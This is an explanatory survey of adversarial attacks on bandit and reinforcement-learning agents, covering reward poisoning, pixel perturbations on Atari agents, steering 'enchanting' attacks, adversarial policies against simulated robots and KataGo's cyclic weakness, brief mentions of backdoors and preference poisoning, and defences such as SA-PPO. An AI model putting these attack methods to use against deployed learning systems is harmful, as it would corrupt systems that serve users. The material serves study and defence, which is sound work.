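# Data poisoning and decision-time attacks on bandits and reinforcement learning

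## Bandits, reinforcement learning and the two places to attack

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error, without being given the right answers. After each action it receives a number, called the reward, that scores the result, and over many tries it shifts towards actions that score well. Companies use such methods to pick news articles, place advertisements and set prices, and researchers use them to train game players, robots and driving systems. The simplest version of the problem is the multi-armed bandit, in which the program's choices don't affect the situations it faces next.

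An adversarial attack on such a program deliberately changes what it observes, does or learns from, to make it behave badly or as the attacker wishes. The program under attack is called the victim. Researchers mainly study two kinds of attack. A decision-time attack (also called a test-time or evasion attack) misleads a victim that has finished learning. A training-time attack, or poisoning, corrupts the experience the victim learns from, so that it learns to behave badly.

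### Bandits

A news site can choose one headline from a pool to show each visitor, then record whether the visitor clicks. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) uses this as a running example, and *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2010) models the choice of stories for Yahoo's front page in much the same way. Each article is an "arm" and each visit is a "round". A click gives a reward of 1 and no click gives 0, so an article's average reward is its click-through rate. The name "bandit" comes from a gambler who faces a row of slot machines, or one-armed bandits, that look alike but pay differently.

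The basic bandit problem has K arms and T rounds. Each arm has a fixed reward distribution that the algorithm does not know, and each pull of the arm draws from it independently. The algorithm sees only the reward of the arm it pulled, so a site that always shows article 1 gets no data on whether article 2 is better. The algorithm therefore has to divide its rounds between exploring (showing articles it has little data on) and exploiting (showing the one that looks best).

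Regret measures how well an algorithm manages this. Write μ(a) for the mean reward of arm a, μmax for the mean reward of the best arm, and aₜ for the arm that the algorithm pulls in round t. Then

R(T) = μmax · T − Σ μ(aₜ), summed over rounds t = 1 to T.

If the best article draws a click from 5% of readers and another from 4%, each showing of the second adds an average of 0.01 clicks of regret, so ten thousand showings add 100. Some regret is unavoidable, because the site has to try the worse article to learn that it is worse. An algorithm is a no-regret learner if its regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, T, so that the average regret per round goes to zero. When regret grows in proportion to T, the site never stops making the same mistake.

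Two rules for choosing arms recur throughout this literature. The cruder one is epsilon-greedy. With probability 1 − ε, the site shows the article with the best average so far, and with probability ε it shows one at random. If ε is constant, the site keeps showing random articles at the same rate, so regret grows in proportion to T. Shrinking ε over time avoids this, and Slivkins gives a regret bound of about T^(2/3) when ε falls roughly as t^(−1/3).

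The upper-confidence-bound rule, or UCB, directs its exploration at the arms it knows least about. For each article it adds to the average a bonus that is large when the site has shown the article only a few times, and it picks the article with the highest total. In UCB1, the version that Slivkins traces to work by Auer and colleagues in 2002, the total is

average reward of a + √(2 ln T / n(a)),

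where n(a) counts the pulls of arm a so far. Say T is 10,000. An article with 1,000 showings and an average of 0.05 scores about 0.19. One with 100 showings and an average of 0.04 scores about 0.47, so UCB1 shows the second, despite its lower average, because a hundred showings settle very little. The bonus then shrinks as the showings add up. An arm whose mean falls short of the best by a gap Δ gets at most on the order of (log T)/Δ² pulls, which makes its share of the regret about (log T)/Δ. That is very slow growth.

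Pulling an arm less often once it looks bad also gives an attacker an opening, because the arm then has few chances to look better. The regret guarantee assumes that every click comes from the article's own fixed distribution. An attacker who deletes clicks breaks that assumption, and the algorithm can't detect this from the average or the bonus.

Li and colleagues worked with a richer version, the contextual bandit, in which the site receives some facts about the reader, called the context, before picking an article to suit. The site has to learn a policy, which is a rule that assigns an arm to every context, rather than a single good arm.

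### States, values and Q-learning

A lurid headline may win today's click and put the reader off the site for good. The bandit model has no way to count that cost, because each round starts afresh. The Markov decision process (MDP) does. It consists of

- a set of states, the situations in which the agent (the learning program) can find itself, here perhaps "curious reader" and "bored reader";
- a set of actions, here the articles;
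- transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′;
- a reward function R, which scores each step;
- a discount factor γ, usually between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward three steps away counts for 0.729 of its face value.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. Many victims see only an observation of the state, such as a camera image.

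A policy, written π, assigns to each state an action or a probability for each action. Its value function V(s) is the total discounted reward that the agent can expect if it starts in state s and follows π. The Q-function is a finer instrument: Q(s, a) is the expected total if the agent first takes action a in state s and follows π from then on. For the best possible policy the Q-function satisfies the Bellman equation,

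Q(s, a) = expected value of [ r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) ],

with the maximum taken over the actions a′ available in the next state s′. An agent that knew this function would need nothing else, since in every state it could take the action with the highest Q.

Q-learning estimates the function from experience. The agent keeps a table with one number for every pair of state and action, and after each step it moves one entry part of the way towards what it has just seen:

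Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) · Q(s, a) + α · [ r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) ].

The learning rate α sets how far the entry moves. The agent usually picks its actions by epsilon-greedy, now using the Q-table instead of the averages. Suppose an entry is 2, with α = 0.1, γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 and a best next value of 3. The bracket is then 3.7, and the entry rises to 2.17. If someone changes the reward from 1 to −1 before it reaches the agent, the bracket is 1.7 and the entry falls to 1.97. The action now looks slightly worse than before, when it should look better. If this was the best action in its state, the lowered value also enters the bracket for every state that leads there, so a false reward in one state can change the agent's behaviour in others.

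When there are too many states for a table, as with video frames, a neural network computes the Q-values or the policy directly from the input. This is called deep reinforcement learning.

Algorithms also differ in where their experience comes from, and the survey *Security of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Demontis, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) sorts them into three kinds. On-policy methods learn only from data that the current policy gathers. Off-policy methods can also use data from a different or older policy; the deep Q-network, for instance, keeps a buffer of recent steps and trains on random samples from it. Both are forms of online learning, because the agent acts while it learns. In offline (or batch) learning, the agent learns from a fixed dataset that someone else collected, without taking any actions itself.

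### Where an attacker can enter

One turn of the loop between agent and environment runs as follows, and an attacker can break in at every step.

1. The agent receives an observation of the current state. An attacker can falsify it, for example by altering pixels in a camera image, while the true state stays as it was.
2. The agent chooses an action. An attacker can intercept it and send a different one to the environment.
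3. The environment moves to a new state. An attacker can change the transition itself, by physically altering the surroundings or by controlling something else that moves in them.
4. The environment returns a reward. An attacker can raise or lower it before it reaches the agent.
5. A learning agent updates its estimates, or a log stores the step for later training. An attacker can edit the stored record.

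*Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also counts the policy as a target, alongside the environment, observations, rewards and actions.

Some of these attacks require access to the victim's software, but where the reward comes from the public, anyone can supply a false one. *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2020) describes a chatbot that learns from the mood of users' replies. If the chatbot compliments a user and the user feigns anger, it records a negative reward for a good remark.

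Attackers also differ in what they know. A white-box attacker knows the victim's internals and, in some papers, the environment's rewards and transitions as well, while a black-box attacker lacks such knowledge. The terms are ambiguous because an attacker may know the victim's internals but not the environment, or the reverse. Most theoretical work studies attack cost, usually the total size of the attacker's changes.

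### Frozen policies and learners

Suppose the news site stops learning one evening and keeps its current policy, which is now a frozen policy. An attacker who feeds it false descriptions of readers can make it show the wrong articles for as long as the false descriptions keep coming. When they stop, an honest description gets the same article as before the attack, because such attacks "do not modify π itself", as Zhang and colleagues put it, where π is the policy. The effects on the world can outlast the attack, though. A car that one false image sent off the road stays off it, and readers who left the news site in disgust may not return.

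Now suppose the site keeps learning, and the attacker deletes the clicks on one article for a week. The article's average falls, so the site seldom shows it, even after the attacker has gone, because the policy has changed. The policy may recover as honest clicks gradually dilute the corrupted record, but the site can collect those clicks only when it shows the article. If the site freezes its policy at the end of that week, the damage is permanent.

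The class of an attack depends on whether the victim is learning from what the attacker changes, not on where the attacker intervenes. Swapping the victim's action, for example, can belong to either class. Radanović, Singla and colleagues (2022), in the conference tutorial *Adversarial Sequential Decision Making*, list it among the ways to attack a fixed policy, while *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) lists it as a form of poisoning. The swap causes one bad move in both cases, but a learner also learns the wrong thing from it, because it attributes the outcome to the action it chose rather than the one the environment received. Tampering with rewards, by contrast, has no effect on a frozen policy that acts on observations alone.

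Timing does not determine whether an attack is poisoning either, so the phrase "training-time" is misleading here. An online reward attack happens round by round while the system serves real users, yet it counts as poisoning because the altered reward arrives after the action and can do harm only through the update that follows. "Training time" therefore means any time at which the victim learns, which for a news site may be the whole time it operates. Zhang and colleagues distinguish this online case from the poisoning of a stored dataset, which they consider easier because the attacker has all the data at once. An online attacker has to decide on each change before knowing what the victim will do next.

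Some definitions also include the attacker's aim. *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes training-time attacks as attempts to instil a target policy chosen by the attacker, and test-time attacks as attempts to degrade performance. This distinction fits the typical cases, but the survey by Demontis and colleagues also includes decision-time attacks that steer the victim to a particular state and training-time attacks that only stop it from learning its task. An attacker with access at both training and decision time can combine the two in a backdoor, which is behaviour planted during training that appears only when a trigger is present.

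### Origins of the two strands

Research on poisoning grew out of two earlier lines of work. The first is the data poisoning of supervised learners, programs that learn from labelled examples. The attacker changes the labels, and the learner adopts the wrong rule. The training-time part of the same tutorial, *Adversarial Sequential Decision Making* (2022), explains why this does not carry over directly. Relabelling works on an agent that copies recorded actions, but most agents learn from reward, so the attacker has to make the wrong behaviour rewarding. The second line of work was not about attacks. Zhang and Parkes (2008), in *Value-Based Policy Teaching with Active Indirect Elicitation*, and Zhang, Parkes and Chen (2009), in *Policy teaching through reward function learning*, studied how an interested party could offer an agent limited rewards so that it follows the policy the party prefers.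 If the party is malicious, this is reward poisoning, and Zhang, Ma and colleagues cite the work under that heading. The idea then spread to bandits, where Jun, Ma and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits*, placed an attacker between the world and the algorithm. The survey of earlier work in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) covers the poisoning of rewards, actions, transitions and stored batches. Research on decision-time attacks began with image classifiers. Researchers had found that changes too small for a person to notice could make a classifier mislabel a picture, and Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, tried such "adversarial examples" on trained game-playing agents.

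## Trained game players: altered pixels and hostile opponents

Huang and colleagues attacked agents that played Atari video games from the screen alone. The agents' policies were frozen, and the attacker could change only the images passing from the game to the neural network.

### The fast gradient sign method

To compute the changes, they borrowed the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) from research on image classifiers. It is easiest to understand for a linear function, which multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results:

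g(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ.

Suppose an attacker wants to raise g as far as possible but may move each pixel by at most ε. The images that the attacker may show form the perturbation set, here every image whose pixels all lie within ε of the true ones. Each pixel adds its own term to the sum, so the attacker can treat them one at a time, raising a pixel by ε where its weight is positive and lowering it by ε where the weight is negative. The best change is therefore

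η = ε · sign(w),

and it raises g by ε · (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|).

The attacker changes each pixel by at most ε, but the total effect grows with the number of pixels. The Atari agents received the last four screens, each shrunk to 84 by 84 grey pixels with a brightness between 0 and 1, for a total of 28,224 numbers. With ε = 0.001, the attacker changes g by about 28 times the average size of a weight. Switching 28 pixels of average weight from black to white would have the same effect but would be easy to notice.

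A neural network isn't linear, but over a small region it is often close to linear, and its gradient then takes the place of the weights. The attacker picks a loss J, a number that rises as the output gets worse, and works out how J responds to each pixel. The change is

η = ε · sign(∇ₓJ).

For a classifier, J measures how far the output is from the correct label. An Atari screen has no correct label, so Huang and colleagues used the policy's most probable action instead, assuming that a trained agent plays well. J is then the negative logarithm of the probability the policy gives that action, so raising J makes the policy less likely to choose it.

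This works only if the output varies smoothly with the pixels. Two of the three training algorithms in the study, TRPO and A3C, produce a probability for every action. The third, the deep Q-network (DQN), computes Q-values and takes the action with the highest. Say the values are 2.0 for "up" and 1.9 for "down". The agent plays "up" with certainty. If a tiny change to the image moves the values to 1.99 and 1.91, it still plays "up" with certainty, so the gradient is zero for almost every image and gives the attacker no direction to push in. Huang and colleagues therefore passed the Q-values through a softmax,

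p(a) = e^Q(a) / Σ e^Q(b), summed over all actions b,

which turns them into probabilities. The first pair gives "up" a probability of 0.525 and the second pair 0.520, so the loss now registers the change. The softmax serves only to compute the perturbation. The agent under attack still takes the action with the highest Q-value.

### What small changes did to Atari agents

The experiment covered the games Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. For each game and algorithm, Huang and colleagues trained five policies from different random starting weights and attacked up to three of the best. Each result is the average score over ten rollouts, or runs of the game.

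In many cases, changing pixel values by ε = 0.001 cut the score by half or more. An ordinary 8-bit image has 256 brightness levels, about 0.004 apart, so saving the picture in that format erases a change this small. The networks' sensitivity is remarkable, but it is less of a threat in practice because an attacker would have to alter the pixel values after the computer decodes the image and before they enter the network.

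Another version of the attack concentrated the same total change on a few pixels, where anyone could see it. This version did the most damage at a given ε. In one Pong example, the computed change amounted to a fake ball below the real one.

DQN agents were the most susceptible, especially to small changes spread over the whole image. The ranking of the algorithms is tentative because there were so few policies for each game and algorithm. For A3C on Seaquest, only one policy was good enough to use.

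The attacks so far were white-box, meaning that the attacker had the victim's weights. Huang and colleagues also tested a black-box attacker that had the game simulator but not the weights, so it computed the changes on a separate agent and applied them to the victim. These changes did less harm than white-box ones when the separate agent used the same algorithm with different starting weights, and less still when it used a different algorithm, though in most games the drop in score remained large. The few-pixel attacks worked almost as well as they did in the white-box setting. The weakness therefore can't be an accident of one network's weights. Agents that learn the same game presumably come to rely on similar features of the screen.

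The agent failed because it misperceived the game, which was in a state it normally handled well. At the smallest ε, a person would not have noticed any change in the picture.

### Choosing the moment, and choosing the destination

Huang and colleagues altered every frame, which is wasteful. While the ball in Pong is far from the paddle, a wrong move costs nothing. Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, attacked only at moments that seemed to matter. An episode of L steps offers 2^L ways to choose those moments, far too many to search, so they used a rule of thumb:

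c(s) = highest action probability in state s − lowest action probability in state s.

The attacker acts when c(s) reaches a threshold β. If the policy gives three actions probabilities of 0.90, 0.06 and 0.04, c is 0.86 and the choice is probably important, whereas probabilities of 0.35, 0.33 and 0.32 give a c of 0.03 and the choice matters little. For DQN agents, the probabilities again come from a softmax. The rule assumes that a strong preference marks a critical moment, which is reasonable for a well-trained agent but doubtful for a poorly trained one.

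At each step they attacked, Lin and colleagues tried to make the agent take the action its policy rated lowest, using a slower but stronger method than FGSM. Across five Atari games, attacking 25% of the steps did as much damage on average as attacking all of them.

Their second tactic, the "enchanting attack", steers the agent to a state of the attacker's choosing. It works as follows.

1. A separate network learns from video to predict future screens from the current screen and a series of actions.
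2. The attacker samples 2,000 action sequences, keeps the 400 whose predicted endings come closest to the target, samples again around those, and settles on the best sequence after a few repetitions.
3. The attacker alters the current image so that the agent takes the first action of that sequence.
4. The game moves on, and the attacker plans afresh from the new state.

For targets up to 40 steps ahead, the attack worked more than 70% of the time in three of the five games. It did worse in Seaquest and Chopper Command, where enemies appear at random and make the attack's predictions less accurate. Lin and colleagues generated the targets by playing random actions from a saved point, so the agent could reach them, but they weren't chosen to be harmful. The experiment therefore shows that an attacker can steer the agent, but leaves open whether the attacker could steer it into a disastrous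 state.

Steering also makes it harder to tell why the agent fails. Its first wrong move comes from misreading an altered image, but twenty moves later it may be in a state it seldom visited in training, where it might play badly even if the images were unaltered.

Both tactics rely on hand-made rules, whereas later attackers learn theirs. The software library released with *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) includes attackers that use reinforcement learning to find damaging false observations.

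### An opponent that never stands up

Few attackers can edit the numbers inside someone else's machine, but a pedestrian can walk in front of a self-driving car, and a trader can place orders that a rival's program will read. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) studied this kind of attacker, who takes part in the game as the other player without altering any channel.

The victims were simulated robots from earlier work by Bansal and colleagues. They had learned two-player contests by self-play, meaning practice against copies or older versions of the players. The attacker could watch a victim's actions but not look inside its network. Because the victim was no longer learning, it behaved like a fixed part of the environment, which left an ordinary one-player problem that standard reinforcement learning could solve. The attacker trained an adversary for 20 million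 timesteps, less than 3% of the 680 million to 1,360 million used to train the victims.

In a game called You Shall Not Pass, a humanoid runner tries to get past a blocker. The normal blocker won 47% of the time, and the adversarial blocker won 86%. The adversarial blocker lay contorted on the ground and never stood up, and the runner fell over without being touched.

To find out why, Gleave and colleagues hid the blocker's position from the runner by fixing that part of its input at a typical starting value. The runner then lost 78% of games against the normal blocker, up from 47%, but won 99% against the adversary. This showed that the adversary, lying in a heap on the floor, had been winning because the runner could see it, not because it was physically in the way.

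Perhaps any strange opponent would have had this effect. Gleave and colleagues checked that too, with one opponent that moved at random and another that lay limp. Both won less than 1% of games in You Shall Not Pass and in sumo wrestling, although they won 30% to 50% in a penalty shoot-out. So, outside the shoot-out, unfamiliarity alone was not enough. Self-play had not prepared the runner for random flailing any more than for the adversary's contortions, and it coped with the flailing. The adversary had found the particular unfamiliar postures that the network mishandled, which puts this attack closer to the altered pixels than it first appears. (An opponent's movements can also set off a backdoor, but that requires someone to tamper with training, and these victims had trained normally.)

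The attack did not always work. In humanoid sumo, where a player who falls loses, the adversary learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over while trying to tackle it in 88% of games, but against two others the adversary did worse than ordinary opponents. The adversary also did badly when the players were four-legged "ants" instead of humanoids. Gleave and colleagues attribute this to the attacker controlling fewer of the victim's inputs, since the victim sees 15 numbers for an ant's joint positions and 24 for a humanoid's. They may be right, but an ant is also harder to topple, and the comparison can't separate the two explanations.

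Training the runner further against the adversary cut the adversary's win rate from 87% to about 10%. A newly trained adversary then beat the improved runner at least as often as the first had beaten the original. This new adversary won by lying down and tripping the runner. Gleave and colleagues found it somewhat encouraging that the adversary now had to make contact, and they hoped that many more rounds of such training might give real protection.

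### Superhuman Go programs

Lin and colleagues found that A3C agents, generally the better players, also resisted attack better than DQN agents in most games, and suggested that stronger agents may be more robust. The humanoid experiments couldn't test this because the humanoids played below human level. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked a much stronger victim in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*.

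In the board game Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid. A player captures a connected group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it, and the player who controls more of the board at the end wins. KataGo, the strongest public Go program at the time, learned by playing against itself. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and its tree search examines possible future moves. Researchers measure the amount of search in visits per move. Wang and colleagues estimate that at 4,096 visits per move, KataGo is far stronger than the best humans.

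The attacker could run KataGo's network on any position but could not see its weights. The adversary started from random weights and trained by playing against frozen copies of KataGo, first weak early versions and then stronger ones. It learned only from its own moves. When it searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

The first weakness the adversary exploited was that KataGo, with its search turned off, would pass too early. The adversary, ahead under the strict scoring rules for computer Go, then passed as well, which ended the game. The adversary won 99.9% of games after training with 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. KataGo had trained under the same rules, so the result was not just a dispute over scoring. A hard-coded ban on premature passing stopped the attack completely.

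Wang and colleagues then attacked the patched program and found a more serious weakness, which the cyclic attack exploits. The adversary gets KataGo to build a ring of stones around a small group of the adversary's stones, then surrounds and captures the ring. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99%, often until one move before the capture. The adversary won 97% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move. It still won 72% at ten million visits, which take over an hour per move on good home hardware. Training the adversary took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, yet it plays so badly that human amateurs beat it.

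Without further training, the adversary also won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs, even though it loses to amateurs. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert and one of the researchers, learned the attack from the game records and beat a top KataGo bot in 14 of 15 online games listed in *Human games*, a page on the project's website.

KataGo received the exact position of every stone, and its opponent made only legal moves, so the remaining explanation is that the network wrongly evaluated positions it had rarely encountered. KataGo's creator, David Wu, offers an explanation of this error in Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*. A group's survival usually depends on its "eyes", the empty points it encloses. As a rule of thumb, an eye is false if the opponent holds two or more of the four corner points around it. The rule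 works for ordinary groups but fails for groups that loop back on themselves. Wu argues that because loops are rare in self-play, the network applies what it learned from ordinary groups to looped ones and misjudges them.

Self-play makes such gaps likely. A program that always starts from the opening position and plays sensible moves sees only the positions those moves lead to. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) cites Trudeau and Bowling's finding that this can leave the program with too little training on important later positions. It also uses Zhou and Riis's distinction between a champion, which beats its rivals, and an expert, which plays correctly in every position.

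### Attempts to defend them

Practice on rare positions did not cure KataGo's weakness, which suggests that their rarity was not the only cause. From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of the program's practice games from hand-written cyclic positions. The old adversary soon won almost no games, but after more training it won 47% of them at 4,096 visits.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested later versions of this defence and two other defences. The first two rows of the table come from Wang and colleagues, and the rest from Tseng and colleagues.

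| Victim | Attack | Victim's visits per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | Cyclic | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, May 2023, some practice on cyclic positions | Cyclic, retrained | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023, more practice | Cyclic, retrained | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | "Gift" | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, May 2024, still more practice | Cyclic, retrained | 65,536 | 56% |
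| KataGo after nine rounds against new adversaries | Cyclic, final adversary | 65,536 | 42% |
| KataGo after nine rounds against new adversaries | Cyclic, separately trained | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic, retrained | 65,536 | 78% |

Extra search helped the December 2023 version. At 65,536 visits, the cyclic attacker won only 27% of games against it, according to *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research organisation FAR.AI. The May 2024 version, which had more training, lost more than half its games at that setting to a new adversary. In the "gift" attack, which involves no ring, KataGo needlessly gives up two stones and then can't recapture because the rules forbid repeating an earlier position.

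The second defence was the one Gleave and colleagues had hoped for. Tseng and colleagues alternated nine times between training an adversary against KataGo and training KataGo against the adversary. The final KataGo beat the adversaries from earlier rounds, but not the last one, and a separate adversary trained with less than 5% of the computing power used to train KataGo won 81% of games at 512 visits. That adversary won only 4% at 4,096 visits, so the defence helped somewhat. All the adversaries from the nine rounds used rings, which differed in size, position and the stones inside them. A human who understands one ring can handle the others about equally well, but KataGo had to learn them piecemeal.

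The third defence changed the type of network. KataGo used a convolutional network, in which each layer mostly combines information from neighbouring points, and this might make a large ring hard to recognise. Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program on a vision transformer, a design without this local bias, until it played at about the level of top humans. It lost 78% of games to a retrained cyclic adversary. Even the original adversary, which had never played against it, won 2.5% of games at 512 visits. So convolution is not the cause, though a better network may still reduce the damage. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) combined the two designs and cut the cyclic attack's chance of success from 70% to 24% on 24 of Wang and colleagues' games. However, those games came from an old adversary, and KataGo had also learned to beat old adversaries.

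Lack of coverage only partly explains the weakness. Training had left out cyclic positions, but when the developers added thousands of games with them, the network learned those cases and little about the next variant. Wu points to the number of variants, since rings differ in size, in their eyes, in the empty points around them and in the other groups involved, and these features combine in far more ways than anyone can write down. Wu says KataGo now judges the vast majority of its former problem positions correctly, but the underlying problem is "still unsolved".

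This was still true in 2026, as far as published tests show. In July KataGo's developers released transformer networks stronger than all their earlier ones, and in late August they began using them for self-play. They have announced gains in strength and efficiency but no test against cyclic attacks, and the earlier vision transformer gives little reason to expect the new networks to be immune.

Wang and colleagues had also suggested training against a varied population of opponents, as DeepMind did for the video game StarCraft. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports discouraging results from the fighting game Street Fighter, where newly trained opponents beat frozen agents from such a "league" 94% of the time, about as often as they beat agents trained without one. The test covered only one game and three training runs, so it doesn't settle whether the approach would help in Go.

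All of these victims were frozen, so the attacker could practise against a fixed target for as long as necessary. Tseng and colleagues propose removing that advantage by letting the victim keep learning while attackers probe it. The victim's opponents would then be supplying its training data.

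## Simulated robots against an adversary that learns

The adversaries in wrestling and Go learned by practising against a frozen victim. An attacker who falsifies observations can practise too. It then learns which false readings do the most harm over a whole episode, whereas a formula such as the fast gradient sign method treats each reading separately. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, set out the theory of such attacks. (They are a different team from the Zhang and colleagues who studied reward poisoning.)

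### The state-adversarial MDP

If an attacker shifts a car's GPS reading by a few metres, the car's true position is unchanged, but the car steers by the false one and may hit a wall. Zhang and colleagues describe such cases with a state-adversarial Markov decision process, or SA-MDP. This is an ordinary MDP plus a perturbation set B(s), which contains the false states that the attacker may show when the true state is s.

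1. The environment is in state s.
2. The attacker picks a false state ŝ from B(s).
3. The victim sees only ŝ and draws its action from π(a | ŝ).
4. The environment pays the reward and moves on from the true state s.

For a robot, B(s) usually contains every set of sensor readings in which each number lies within ε of its true value.

Take a frozen policy π, and let V(s) be the total discounted reward it can expect from state s when the attacker does its worst. Then

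V(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of Σ π(a | ŝ) · P(s′ | s, a) · [ R(s, a, s′) + γ · V(s′) ],

summed over actions a and next states s′. The false state ŝ appears only inside the policy, because it affects nothing but the choice of action. The rewards and transitions depend on the true state s. An ordinary Bellman equation takes a maximum over actions, but here the policy is fixed and only the attacker has a choice, so the equation takes a minimum over false states. The term V(s′) makes the attacker far-sighted: it will let the robot take a good step now if that step leads to a fall later.

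We can solve the equation by starting with any guess for V, computing the right-hand side for every state, and repeating with the new values. Each pass multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so the values converge to a single answer.

### The attacker's own decision problem

For a fixed policy, finding the worst adversary is itself an ordinary MDP, with the attacker as the agent:

- its state is the true state s;
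- its action is the false state ŝ that it shows;
- its reward is −r whenever the victim's reward is r;
- the next state is s′ with probability Σ π(a | ŝ) · P(s′ | s, a), summed over the actions a;
- a false state outside B(s) brings a penalty so large that showing it never pays.

As in the wrestling matches, the frozen victim is part of the attacker's environment, so standard results about MDPs apply. A worst-case adversary exists, and it needs neither randomness nor memory. An attacker who doesn't know the transition probabilities can search for it with any reinforcement learning algorithm. All this requires a frozen victim, because a victim that was still learning would change its response to the same false state.

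### What the victim can hope for

A small example from Zhang and colleagues shows that the victim's side of the problem is harder. The example has three states and two actions. Action 1 leaves the victim where it is, and action 2 moves it to the next state, with state 3 leading back to state 1. In state 1 only action 2 earns a reward of 1, and in states 2 and 3 only action 1 does. The discount factor is 0.99, and the attacker may show the victim any of the three states at any time.

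Without an attacker, the best policy always takes the rewarded action and has a value of 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100 from any state. The values under attack are as follows.

| Policy | From state 1 | From state 2 | From state 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best policy without an attacker | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Toss a coin in every state | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Always action 1 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Always action 2 | 33.7 | 33.0 | 33.3 |

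The best ordinary policy earns nothing because the attacker shows state 2 when the victim is in state 1, and state 1 when the victim is in state 2 or 3, so the victim always takes the wrong action. The same happens to every deterministic policy that uses both actions. A coin toss doesn't depend on the observation, so false observations don't affect it. No deterministic policy does as well as the coin toss from all three states, although "always action 1" does better from two of them. This can't happen in an ordinary MDP, where some deterministic policy always does at least as well as any random one.

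The example also has no best memoryless policy, meaning one that acts on the current observation alone and does at least as well as every other from every state. Such a policy would have to match the 100 that always taking action 1 earns from states 2 and 3, so it must always take action 1 when it sees either of them. If it ever took action 2 on seeing state 1, the attacker could show it state 1 while it was in state 2 or 3, and it would earn less than 100. So it must take action 1 everywhere, which earns nothing from state 1, where the coin earns 50. A designer who knows how often episodes begin in each state can still look for the policy with the best average.

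Zhang and colleagues also proved a limit on the damage. Let D be the largest change that any false state in B(s) can make to the victim's action probabilities, in any state s. They measure the change by total variation distance, which runs from 0 (no change) to 1 (no overlap). If a false reading moves the probabilities of two actions from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.7 and 0.3, the distance is 0.2. With Rmax as the largest size of any single reward, the attacker can lower the value of a state by at most

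2 · [ 1 + γ/(1 − γ)² ] · Rmax · D.

For the coin-tosser, D is 0, so the loss is 0. For other policies, the limit can be very loose. With γ = 0.99 and Rmax = 1, D is multiplied by 19,802. No policy in the example can lose more than 100, so the formula is informative only if D is below about 0.005. Its practical use is as a hint to train policies that act alike on similar readings, since an attacker has less influence over them.

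### A failure without a neural network

The altered pixels defeated the Atari agents because the agents' networks responded strongly to changes that should not have mattered. A more stable network is not a complete defense, however. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, showed that even an agent with no network can be vulnerable.

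The agent moves around a grid of cells and stores its policy and values in exact tables. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 1 and ends the game, and each step into a trap gives a reward of −1. Without an attacker, the agent walks straight to the goal. The attacker can report the agent's position as one of the four neighbouring cells. The worst adversary, computed as above, makes the agent step into a trap over and over without reaching the goal, so its total reward falls without limit.

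The tables contain no errors, so the weakness is in the policy. Next to a trap, the right move in one cell can be fatal in the cell beside it, and an agent that acts on its reported position will sometimes make the fatal move. Smoothing doesn't remove this problem. It corrects a mistake when a network gives different actions for two readings that require the same one, but when the readings require different actions, it forces a compromise that may be wrong for both.

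Memory can help because an agent's past positions and moves give it some evidence about where it can be now, whatever the latest reading. Against a fixed adversary, the agent faces a partially observable MDP, in which observations give incomplete information about the state and good policies usually depend on the past. Zhang and colleagues gave the grid to a standard solver for such problems, which produced a controller with eight memory states that earned close to the full reward under the same attack. The controller faced only that adversary, though, and a new adversary trained against it might do better.

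### Smoothing the policy

The 2020 paper's defence, SA-PPO, addresses the fragile network. It builds on proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used algorithm that improves a policy in small steps over rounds of training. Here, a robot's policy sets an average command for each motor, and the actual commands vary randomly around that average.

1. The agent acts without an attacker, and the program records the states it visits.
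2. For each recorded state s, the program searches B(s) for the false state that moves the average commands furthest.
3. It turns the size of that movement into a penalty, equal to half the squared distance between the two sets of commands, after scaling each command by its usual variation.
4. It adjusts the network to raise the reward and lower the penalty. A number κ sets how much the penalty counts.

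The search in step 2 can't start from the true state and follow the gradient, because the distance there is at its minimum of zero, which makes the gradient zero too. One version of SA-PPO avoids this by adding random noise to the search. Another uses convex relaxation to compute an upper limit on how far the network's output can move for any state in B(s), and penalises that limit instead.

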